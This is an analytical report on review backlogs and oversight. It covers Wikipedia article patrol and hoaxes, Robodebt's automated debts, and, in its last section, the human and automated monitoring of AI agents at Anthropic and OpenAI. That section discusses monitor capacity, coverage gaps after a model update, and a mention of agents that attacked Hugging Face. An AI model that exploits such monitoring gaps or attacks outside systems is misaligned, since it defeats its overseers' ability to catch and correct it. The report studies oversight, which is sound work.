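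Supporters of hiding new articles from search engines until they are reviewed argued that spammers and paid authors write mainly to appear in search results, which an unreviewed advertisement can do after 90 days. Kaldari, a participant who opposed the change, replied that the most harmful articles usually disappear within days. He also worried that a vandal could put the tag that hides pages from search engines into text shared by many pages, removing all of them from search results. And if reviewers took a year, honest newcomers would wait that long for their articles to appear in search results.

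Other participants pointed out that removing the tag doesn't take effect at once. Google may ignore a tagged page and not return to it for months, so a good article could stay hidden long after a reviewer approved it. Meanwhile, other websites can copy the article without the tag and appear in search results in its place. If these participants are right, the rule delays good articles by more than 90 days and doesn't fully keep bad ones out of search results.

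The queue was almost empty by late October 2022, which made the request less urgent. After further objections, its supporters dropped it, and the limit stayed at 90 days.

Reviewers are advised to start with the oldest articles because search engines may already list them. An article past its deadline can still mislead new readers, so a late review prevents some of the harm, whereas the same rule would waste time on the shop's expired refunds.

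### A backlog that keeps coming back

The Signpost's *Special report* (2018), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes a backlog in the tens of thousands in early 2017. English Wikipedia then stopped new users from publishing articles directly, which reduced the number arriving. Later counts come from the Phabricator discussion, from Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter* and from Wikipedia's NPPSORT page (2025), which sorts unreviewed articles by topic:

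| Date | Unreviewed articles |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Tens of thousands |
| Mid-2022 | 14,000 |
| Late October 2022 | 142 |
| Start of October 2023 | 11,626 |
| End of October 2023 | 7,609 |
| Start of the January 2024 drive | 13,650 |
| 10 July 2025 | 13,495 |

In October 2023, reviewers held a "backlog drive", a month in which volunteers earn awards for the number of pages they check. The drive removed about 4,000 articles from the backlog and cut the separate backlog of redirects (pages that only forward readers to another article) from 16,985 to 6,431. By the next drive in January, the article backlog had grown by about 6,000, or roughly 100 a day. At that rate, it would have returned to its pre-October size in about 40 days.

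A few people do much of the reviewing. According to *In focus* (MB, Novem Linguae and Kudpung, 2022), Wikipedia had over 700 authorised reviewers in 2022, but only about 100 were even moderately active and about 25 did most of the work. A participant in the Phabricator discussion said that about half of those with the permission had never used it. A newsletter preserved on Wikipedia's *User talk:Alsee* reports that one person reviewed 28,302 articles that year, nearly 80 a day, and another cleared 49,294 redirects.

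If the first of these reviewers had stopped and nobody had taken over, about 7,000 more articles would have been waiting for review after 90 days. This risk is not visible in a count of permission holders. The number of reviews also doesn't measure how careful they were. At two minutes an article, 80 reviews a day would take more than two and a half hours, and two minutes is hardly enough to check the references in a long article.

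The latest figures cover single topics. Wikipedia's list of unreviewed science and technology articles (2025) had 1,091 entries on 20 December, and the first was 310 days old. By 25 March 2026, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026) listed 603, a fall of 45%, and the first was 200 days old. Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/Culture/Linguistics* (2026) listed only 62 on 26 April, but the first was almost 300 days old. Some articles in 2026 were therefore still unreviewed long after the 90 days. These ages may somewhat overstate the time spent in the queue, because an article that began as a draft or a redirect can enter it months after its creation.

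When Kaldari looked through the older part of the queue in 2022, he found that other editors had already fixed or marked the problems in nearly all the articles without recording a formal review. This was one person's impression, but it suggests that the backlog overstates how many articles nobody has inspected. It also means that official reviewers spend time repeating work.

### Hoaxes that get past the reviewers

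Reviewers also approve some articles that they should have rejected. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 hoax articles that editors had flagged and later deleted. They measured each hoax's survival from the moment a reviewer first handled it to the moment someone flagged it as a possible hoax:

| Time after first review | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
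| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | About 99% |

Reviewers flagged most of the 90% during the first review. Detection was slow after that. A hoax that had survived a day had an even chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Once an article has passed review, nobody is responsible for checking it again, so finding a hoax depends on a sceptical reader. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, gained "good article" status after a quality review and kept it for five years.

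Readers' exposure depends on a small minority of hoaxes. The median hoax that survived at least a week had only three views a day, but 375 hoaxes had more than 1,000 views in total and 24 had more than 10,000. Popular hoaxes tended to be caught slightly sooner, but not soon enough to offset their larger audience.

Editors deleted 88% of the hoaxes within a day of the flag and 99% within a month. For the hoaxes that lasted, nearly all the delay therefore came before anyone flagged them. Neither faster deletion nor the noindex tag, which comes off once a reviewer approves an article, would have helped much.

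These survival times leave out the wait before the first review. That mattered little in the period Kumar and colleagues studied, when 80% of new articles were reviewed within an hour and 95% within a day. With the backlogs of recent years, a hoax could be online for months and still count as caught within an hour of review. The study also covers only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, so the true share that lasts over a year is probably higher. Kumar and colleagues found some undiscovered hoaxes by running a detection program on old articles. The study excludes false sentences in otherwise correct articles because Wikipedia has no label that marks them individually.

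In another experiment, people saw pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and had to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kumar and colleagues' program got 86% on the same pairs. People tended to trust well-formatted articles, while the program also used the author's editing history and how often other articles had already mentioned the subject. Real subjects usually have such mentions, but many hoaxes have none or only a few that someone, perhaps the hoaxer, had recently added.

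Reviewers can normally search for information, but the participants could not. The same bias may still affect experienced editors, because the genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than the actual hoaxes did. A newcomer who writes an honest but untidy article may therefore face more suspicion than a careful hoaxer. Reviewers can also act too quickly for newcomers. After complaints, they agreed to wait an hour instead of 15 minutes before marking most new articles for deletion, so that authors have time to improve them.

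### Drafts and edits that wait for approval

English Wikipedia has a second review queue, Articles for Creation, which is easily confused with new pages patrol. Newer editors submit drafts there, and an experienced editor accepts a draft, declines it with suggestions or rejects it for good. Readers don't normally come across these drafts, and Wikipedia asks search engines not to list them. A backlog there therefore delays good articles rather than leaving bad ones online, as a backlog in new pages patrol does. An accepted draft becomes a live article and should then appear in new pages patrol, so clearing one backlog can add to the other.

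In 2024, editors accepted 12,209 drafts and deleted 104,986, including many that their authors had abandoned for six months. The acceptance rate can change with reviewers' motivation as well as with the quality of drafts. During a reviewing drive in November 2023, it rose from about 16% of reviews to about 31%. Reviewers explained that during a drive people are more willing to review long or complicated drafts, including some good ones that others had avoided. How long a draft waits can therefore depend on how tedious it is to check.

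German Wikipedia applies approval to edits. When someone who is new or not logged in changes an article, readers by default continue to see the last reviewed version until an established user has looked at the change. On 29 June 2024, German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) listed 22,025 users who could do this and gave the following waits for edits by people who were not logged in:

| Share of edits reviewed | Within |
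|---|---|
| Half | 29 minutes |
| 75% | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 15 hours 23 minutes |
| 95% | 3 days 15 hours |

The average wait was 26 hours 42 minutes, more than 50 times the median. The full table of percentiles shows that the fastest 95% account for at most about six hours of that average, so the slowest 5% must have waited at least about 17 days each, on average. Pages that still had unreviewed edits had been waiting nearly 13 days on average. This is longer than the typical wait because a snapshot of pending pages includes slow cases more often than quick ones.

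Whether Wikipedia should publish edits immediately or hold them for review depends on how many are bad and how much harm they do. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are improvements and 20 are vandalism, and reviewers check each one two hours after it is submitted. If the site publishes first, readers see 20 bad edits for two hours. If it holds them, readers miss 80 improvements for two hours. Holding is better only if an hour of a bad edit does more than four times as much harm as an hour of an improvement does good. That may be true of a libel in a biography but not of a typing error in an article about a village.

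This comparison leaves out the effect on newcomers, who may lose interest if nobody else can see their work. Most of them wait only briefly in Germany's system, but one in 20 logged-out edits waits more than three and a half days. Waiting times alone can't establish how many newcomers or vandals give up because of the delay.

### Machine-written articles

The 2012 assumption that an article takes longer to write than to check no longer holds when a chatbot writes it. A person can produce a tidy page with a dozen references in a minute, while a reviewer may need much longer to check whether the references exist and support the text. Under the capacity condition, machine writing can raise both the number of items and the time each one needs. It also makes good formatting easy, so formatting, which misled people in the hoax experiment, becomes an even less reliable sign.

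In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a policy that lets editors nominate articles they suspect are machine-written for *speedy deletion*, which skips the usual discussion. Reviewers therefore don't have to disprove every claim in a text that its author may never have read. In March 2026, editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copyedit one's own text or translate from another language edition. Reviewers now have to judge how a text was produced, and they can mistake human writing for machine writing or the reverse. Administrators can restore a wrongly deleted article, but the author has to notice the deletion and ask.

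The effect on the total workload is less clear than one might assume from the new rules. In *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process* (2025), Samwalton9-WMF of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, looked for a change in the queue of drafts. A colleague's first analysis had been inconclusive, but this one found that monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23% above the earlier average and reviews about 25% above. Some of the increase came from authors resubmitting the same draft, since the number of different drafts rose only about 13%.

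The share of drafts that reviewers accepted stayed about the same, though it should have fallen if poor machine-written drafts had caused the increase. However, the count omits drafts that administrators deleted without a formal review, which members of Samwalton9-WMF's team believed often happens to fully machine-written drafts. The backlog of live articles was about as long in July 2025 as in January 2024, but this doesn't rule out an increase in new articles, because reviewers could have kept it level by checking more of them or checking them faster.

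## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used tax records to demand money from people it believed had been overpaid welfare. It calculated many of these debts from an average income that did not match what the person had earned while on benefit. Lawyers, staff, welfare groups and a tribunal all pointed out the error, but the government went on raising debts this way for more than four years.

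The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy behind it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, later established what each department had known. The legal blog barnoldlaw reprints the overview of its findings in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

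### How an average created a debt

Australian law sets a person's benefit according to what they actually earn in each fortnight. Suppose a woman works from July to December for A$1,000 a fortnight and then loses her job. She receives benefit from January to June, earns nothing and reports this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 in the financial year, which runs from July to June. Under *income averaging*, DHS spreads that sum evenly over the year:

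13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight

The yearly total is right, but she now appears to have earned A$6,500 during the 13 fortnights when she had no income. Suppose, more simply than under the real rules, that recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that. The false debt is then

13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600

With the 10% penalty that DHS could add, the demand comes to A$2,860.

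If the employer had stated that she worked only from July to December, DHS would have assigned A$1,000 to each of those fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and DHS often averaged the income over the whole year.

Averaging can also understate a real debt. If the woman had been on benefit all year and reported none of her earnings, the correct debt would be 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850, provided her benefit was at least A$450 a fortnight. Averaging would give 26 × A$200 = A$5,200.

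DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), though that figure doesn't show how large the differences were. Averages are accurate for people with steady incomes, but Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed DSS data for the Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). On Austaxpolicy, he notes that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

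### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

DHS had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. A mismatch was only the start of an investigation. Compliance officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide payment details.

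In November 2016 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, announced in a press release that a new online system "is now initiating 20,000 compliance interventions a week", up from 20,000 a year (quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*). The two figures count different things, so they don't show a 52-fold rise in the same activity. The old figure is the number of files that officers reviewed, while the new one, according to the Commission, is the number of notifications that DHS sent to recipients. Neither is a count of debts, since some people who received a letter owed nothing.

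The government originally planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Officers investigating 20,000 a year would have needed 43 years to finish, but DHS could send out all the letters in 43 weeks at a rate of 20,000 a week. The officers' capacity had limited how many debts DHS could raise until the government took most of their work out of the process.

The scheme also gave up the benefits of triage. The Commission thought the 20,000 or so files already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money DHS had overpaid. The extra letters therefore went mainly to people less likely to owe a large sum, or anything at all.

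DHS reported that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt once the review was complete. Critics called this a 20% error rate, which DHS denied. The figure can't settle the dispute because the 80% includes false debts like the woman's A$2,600. False-positive rates for bank alerts have the same weakness.

### How recipients came to bear the burden of proof

Robodebt removed the officer's investigation and left the recipient to find the evidence:

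| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Who looked for evidence | A compliance officer, who could require it from employers | The recipient |
| When DHS averaged income | Seldom, and often with the recipient's agreement | Whenever the recipient did not supply other information that DHS accepted |
| How the two sides communicated | The officer contacted the recipient | Mostly online |
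| How far back DHS looked | One year at a time | About five years at the start |

Recipients often could not prove what they had earned. When the scheme began, DHS advised people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed or would not help, and some people did not want a former employer to know they had been on benefits. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online.

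DHS wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and many never responded. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond to attempts to contact them, far more than DHS had assumed in its budget plans. The Commission concluded that DHS could reasonably have expected most people to end up with an averaged debt.

People who responded to the letter could also end up with an averaged debt. The letter asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period. If the woman in the example correctly confirmed that she had earned A$13,000 that year, DHS could average the figure and raise the debt, and it did not warn people of this. By 27 January 2017, according to DHS's figures, 99,404 people had averaged debts, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

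The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a recipient could not easily see that DHS had assigned earnings to the wrong months. If she did not pay, DHS could send debt collectors, take her tax refund or, if she still received benefits, deduct money from her payments. In effect, DHS acted on an unverified figure and relied on her to start the review.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

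The delay in ending Robodebt was not a delay in finding the error. People inside and outside the government identified it repeatedly, beginning before the scheme existed:

| When | Who pointed out the problem | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers and policy staff | Omitted averaging from the proposal to Cabinet |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups | Fixed some faults but kept averaging |
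| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, in an email to the head of the department | Did not engage with her concerns |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member | Neither appealed his ruling nor applied it to other people |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Left the firm's advice in draft |
| March 2019 | The government's own lawyers | Recalculated one person's debt and sought more advice |
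| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser | Conceded a court case and stopped relying on averages alone |

Taylor had already raised her concerns within the department in early 2016, before the online system went live. It therefore took almost no time to detect the flaw in the method, but five years passed between the first legal warning and the decision to stop.

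### Checks that took the rule for granted

DHS planned for as little contact with recipients as possible and told compliance officers to send people back to the online system. When that system failed, DHS had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The temporary staff could help people through the process, but there is little evidence that they could change it. A 2022 Senate committee report, which barnoldlaw (2022) reprints in part, describes a woman with a brain injury whose debt recovery was supposed to stop while her case was under review. This was on her record, but staff could not override the automated process.

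DHS could reassess a debt if the recipient produced evidence of their fortnightly income. This corrected the amount for those who found their payslips but left everyone else's debts in place. In 2017 Tudge had DHS add a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. The Commission accepted that improving the system was part of his motive, but found that he was not open to any significant change to averaging.

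The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, had one of the best opportunities to end the scheme. He began an investigation in early 2017 and asked whether the scheme was legal. The departments sent him a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging as a "last resort" but withheld the 2014 advice that questioned it. When he pressed them, DSS handed over the earlier advice and falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Commission concluded that the two departments had acted to deceive his office.

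In his April 2017 report, which DHS staff had helped shape, the Ombudsman criticised technical faults but did not question whether the law permitted averaging. He was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". In the woman's case, that information was her earnings of A$13,000 for the year, which the system correctly divided by 26. The Ombudsman could therefore confirm that DHS had followed its own rules without finding out whether she owed anything.

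Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The failed review was in one respect worse than no review, because it helped them dismiss critics who were right. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018, but DHS persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

### Tribunal rulings that applied to one person at a time

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), whose members did examine the rule. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* dates Carney's first ruling on a robodebt to March 2017. He and other members set debts aside because an average alone could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

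After each loss, DHS followed the tribunal's directions for that person, looked for other evidence of their income and otherwise ignored the ruling. The law required the government to apply its policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and DHS should have referred such rulings to DSS so DSS could consider an appeal. Carney told the Commission that in his nearly 40 years at the tribunal, DHS had often been quick to appeal when a major policy was at stake. But it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

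An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal. DHS avoided that by accepting each loss, so it lost only one debt at a time. The tribunal also did not publish its first-level decisions, which helped DHS because recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that others had already won on the same point.

Few people could realistically appeal, because the notices did not explain what DHS had done and people had to work it out first. If, for example, 1% of the 99,404 people with averaged debts in January 2017 had appealed and all had won, the tribunal would have corrected about 1,000 debts and left more than 98,000 in place. DHS could still have raised new ones.

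DHS staff may also have missed the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch says in The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) that she had not read the 2017 decision. She told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is only about 33 each, although staff had other work. They didn't need to read every decision closely if someone picked out those that rejected a rule DHS was applying to thousands of other people. The Commission later recommended a system for doing this, and recommended publishing first-level decisions that raise important legal or policy questions.

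### Whether more reviewers would have helped

Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine* attributes Robodebt's failure to the lack of a review stage. It contrasts the scheme with Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority, which also matches data but passes the results to the relevant public bodies to investigate, because some are false positives. Robodebt did lack a review stage in its most automated form, but human involvement did not by itself solve the problem. DHS staff ran a manual version from July 2015, before the online system was ready. They also relied on the employer's annual figure if the recipient did not respond, and the use of averaging rose sharply.

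A reviewer who had to apply the same rule would have repeated the error however much time she had. If DHS had given ten officers an hour each with the woman's file and told them to average her income, they would all have arrived at A$500 a fortnight. A quality check would have passed their work, because the auditor would have used the same rule. Planting wrong debts in the queue to test reviewers would have helped only if whoever planted them recognised an averaged debt as wrong.

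Before Robodebt, the officers who worked on the cases protected people because they could obtain evidence, such as by contacting employers to find out when someone had worked, and could decide that there was no debt. Using such officers again would have returned DHS to a capacity of about 20,000 files a year or required it to hire many more of them, and the savings depended on avoiding that cost.

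Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that people cannot keep up with an automated system. Senior officials had legal warnings from the start, hid them from Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and were under pressure to deliver savings. An agency that wanted to know whether its debts were real might have stopped the scheme after the first complaints. Robodebt is much stronger evidence that correcting individual cases does not fix a faulty rule unless someone who can change the rule learns of the corrections and acts on them.

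The Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. Most of the people who eventually received refunds had probably not yet been affected. At that point, 99,404 people had averaged debts. Even if all of them were among the roughly 381,000 people later refunded, about 280,000 others would remain, although the manual version of the scheme had already affected some of them.

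### The concession in court

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March that no law allowed DHS to treat an average as proof of a debt when someone's income varied. DHS recalculated the debt from other evidence, hoping to reach zero and end the case, instead of defending averaging and obtaining a ruling. It had done much the same after losing at the tribunal.

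But DHS also asked the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had given. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

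Unlike the tribunal's rulings, the declaration was public and addressed the method behind the other debts. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on tax data. The same day, recipients began a class action to get their money back.

### Refunds and cancelled debts

Stopping the scheme did not return the money. The government announced refunds six months later, after the Solicitor-General had advised that it was bound to lose part of the class action:

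| Date | Step | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2020 | Government announces refunds | 470,000 debts, initially estimated at A$721 million |
| 31 July 2020 | Refunds paid so far | A$224 million to more than 145,000 people |
| November 2020 | Government settles the class action on the day set for trial | About 400,000 people |
| June 2021 | Federal Court approves the settlement | A$1.87 billion, including refunds and cancelled debts |
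| October 2022 | A new government drops debts still under review | 197,000 people |

The Commission put the final amounts at A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts. The A$1.87 billion settlement overlaps with these sums, so they can't be added together. The number of victims depends on the definition. In 2023 the government referred to more than 500,000, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That figure would have to include many people who never paid anything.

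Once the government decided to act, it could move quickly because it did not reinvestigate each debt. It refunded or cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, even if the person might have owed something. Bulk reversal suits errors caused by a single rule, but DHS had to know which debts the rule had affected.

The scheme also failed to save money. By September 2019, according to the agency that ran it, the government had spent A$606 million and recovered A$785 million. Refunds of A$746 million would reduce the recovered amount to A$39 million, leaving a loss of about A$567 million before the cost of the lawsuits and inquiries. This estimate is rough because the spending and refunds cover somewhat different periods. The 2015 budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

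### What repayment could not restore

Someone who paid a false debt in January 2017 and got the money back in July 2020 went without it for three and a half years. She might have missed rent or borrowed to buy food, and the refund would not undo that. It also could not return the hours people spent searching for old payslips, or remove the distress of first hearing about a debt from a debt collector.

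Some of the harm was irreversible. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the government raised alleged debts against them. DHS examined at least one of these deaths, but it checked only whether staff had followed procedure, and it missed a failure to record that the man was vulnerable. According to the Attorney-General's Department, neither department reviewed the whole scheme in response to the deaths.

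Nobody can now establish how much of the money people really owed. The Commission could not determine how many debts would have been worth the cost of recovery once payslips were available. If officers had investigated a sample of cases while employers still had the records, the government would have had a much better estimate of real and false debts.

Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would make later review more useful. The Commission proposed that the government publish the rules its automated systems apply and consider creating a body to audit those systems. It also proposed that officials have a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations. Debt recovery would stop while a person disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue, which would give the reviewer time to decide before the person loses money. The Australian Government accepted the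 recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

In 2024, after a public service inquiry had found misconduct by officials, lawyers for the recipients said they would challenge the first settlement and seek more compensation. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025. In March 2026, more than 11 years after DSS staff first questioned averaging, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former senior public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution and cleared four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been the minister for social services when Cabinet approved the scheme.

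## Human review of AI agents' work in 2026

People who use AI agents usually decide for themselves how much to check, and can change their minds from one session to the next, whereas Robodebt's designers decided for everyone how little investigation a debt would get. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, make this choice. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can switch on full auto-approval.

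Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions show only when users acted and don't measure how closely they were watching. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them. Users who reach 750 sessions presumably like the tool, so they may have trusted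 it more than other users did from the start.

Anthropic also examined *tool calls* (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that other companies build on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data. When the researchers checked the classifications, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

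### How many actions are hard to undo

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Claude classified 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At the same rate, a company whose agents made a billion calls a month would have eight million irreversible calls a month.

The 0.8% share of irreversible calls is also uncertain. Claude assessed each call in isolation, so it may have missed harm that built up over several steps. Some calls were probably part of tests and had no real effect. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. If agents take on more work in finance or customer service, the irreversible share could rise.

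Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, a Tech Policy Press article, that "action" tools rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These tools directly change something, for example by editing files, running code or making financial transactions. Irreversible actions may not have grown as fast, because a file edit counts as an action even if someone can easily undo it.

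### A billion decisions and 50 cases a week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company oversees its own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Online monitoring software checks every action before it runs, and offline software analyses the agents' activity afterwards.

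| Stage | Volume |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions that the online monitor analysed | Over 1 billion in August |
| Decisions it blocked | About 1 in 47,000, or some 21,000 in August |
| Transcripts that the offline monitor flagged for further automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| Highest-priority cases sent to people | About 50 a week |

A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, or roughly 4.5 million for every case that reached a person. This ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a decision is a single step, while a case may cover a whole transcript, the record of an agent's work on a task. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the offline system flagged one to two transcripts per 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, with fewer than five decisions in each, which seems too few for research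 and engineering work. The two monitors probably don't cover the same activity or count it in the same way.

Employees at Anthropic also supervise agents as they work and review code, but the count of 50 cases includes neither activity. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that people never look at the other decisions.

People saw about one in 2,000 of the transcripts the offline monitor had flagged. Spending five minutes on each of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week would take about 8,300 hours, the full-time work of about 208 people. That is about 6% of Anthropic's staff of more than 3,500. Anthropic could conceivably assign that many people, but they would probably see many false positives, and alert fatigue might make them more likely to miss the serious cases.

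Whether 50 is enough depends on how many flagged transcripts deserve a person's attention and how well the software ranks them. If 40 a week deserve it and all of them are among the 50, reviewers miss none. If 200 deserve it, reviewers miss at least three-quarters. The blocking rate doesn't show how many deserve it, because one block in 47,000 decisions could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong or that the monitor rarely detects it.

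Anthropic proposes that AI companies report how long they take to review agents' activity, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Mint reports a time of "usually within seconds" for the online monitor, which is software that checks an action before the agent takes it. This is not the review time for the 50 cases, which people can decide only after the agent has acted.

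Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports a longer delay at OpenAI. It describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI, based on the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI used an AI model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and assign risk scores around 30 minutes after a session. By then, someone may already have approved the agent's code and added it to the company's software. At Anthropic, people read about 30 summaries a week. Even when software reviews almost everything, people still have to make the hardest judgement. In June, for example, OpenAI's responders underestimated an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

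A monitor can also fall behind when a company changes its model. The new model may immediately behave differently, but the monitor still uses rules written for the old one until someone updates them. During that time, the monitor may catch fewer problems than before, even with the same 99.9% coverage.

### Agents waiting for people

Employees at Anthropic now have less time to supervise each hour of agents' work. By August, agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Agents first worked more hours than employees in March, the Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. The ratio measures the hours of work to supervise but not the amount of output to read, because agents and people produce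 different amounts in an hour.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produced. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week, and if the agents' output doubled, reading it would fill the whole week. The estimate covers only reading, and checking a claim against its source or deciding whether a plan is sensible would take longer.

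Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person's input. According to the article's summary, however, such waiting accounted for 80% of session delays, which would be a smaller share of the total time. Some of the waiting may be harmless, because an employee can leave a session open while in a meeting or working with another agent.

An agent that waits for an answer does no damage in the meantime, so a shortage of human attention only causes delay, as it does at a patent office. Output that nobody has to approve is dangerous because an agent can send a report or change a file without asking, and the action stands if its user has no time to read the result.

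Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions with Claude. These figures do not measure its share of the working day, and building a dashboard is not itself a review of agents' work. But the increase suggests that employees are trying to identify which work to check instead of reading all of it.

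Reviewing code has become the slowest part of programmers' work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic regards this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a change takes seven hours to write and three to review, an agent that writes it ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 3.7 and raises review's share of the time from 30% to 81%. Making the agent ten times faster again would save only another 38 minutes. A company in this position has a strong incentive to shorten the review.

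### A company that doubled its output of code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which other developers can inspect before someone merges it into the shared code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

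The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people acting as reviewers grew only by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining the shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to human attention:

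| Human review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | For every 100 pull requests before | Out of 310 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

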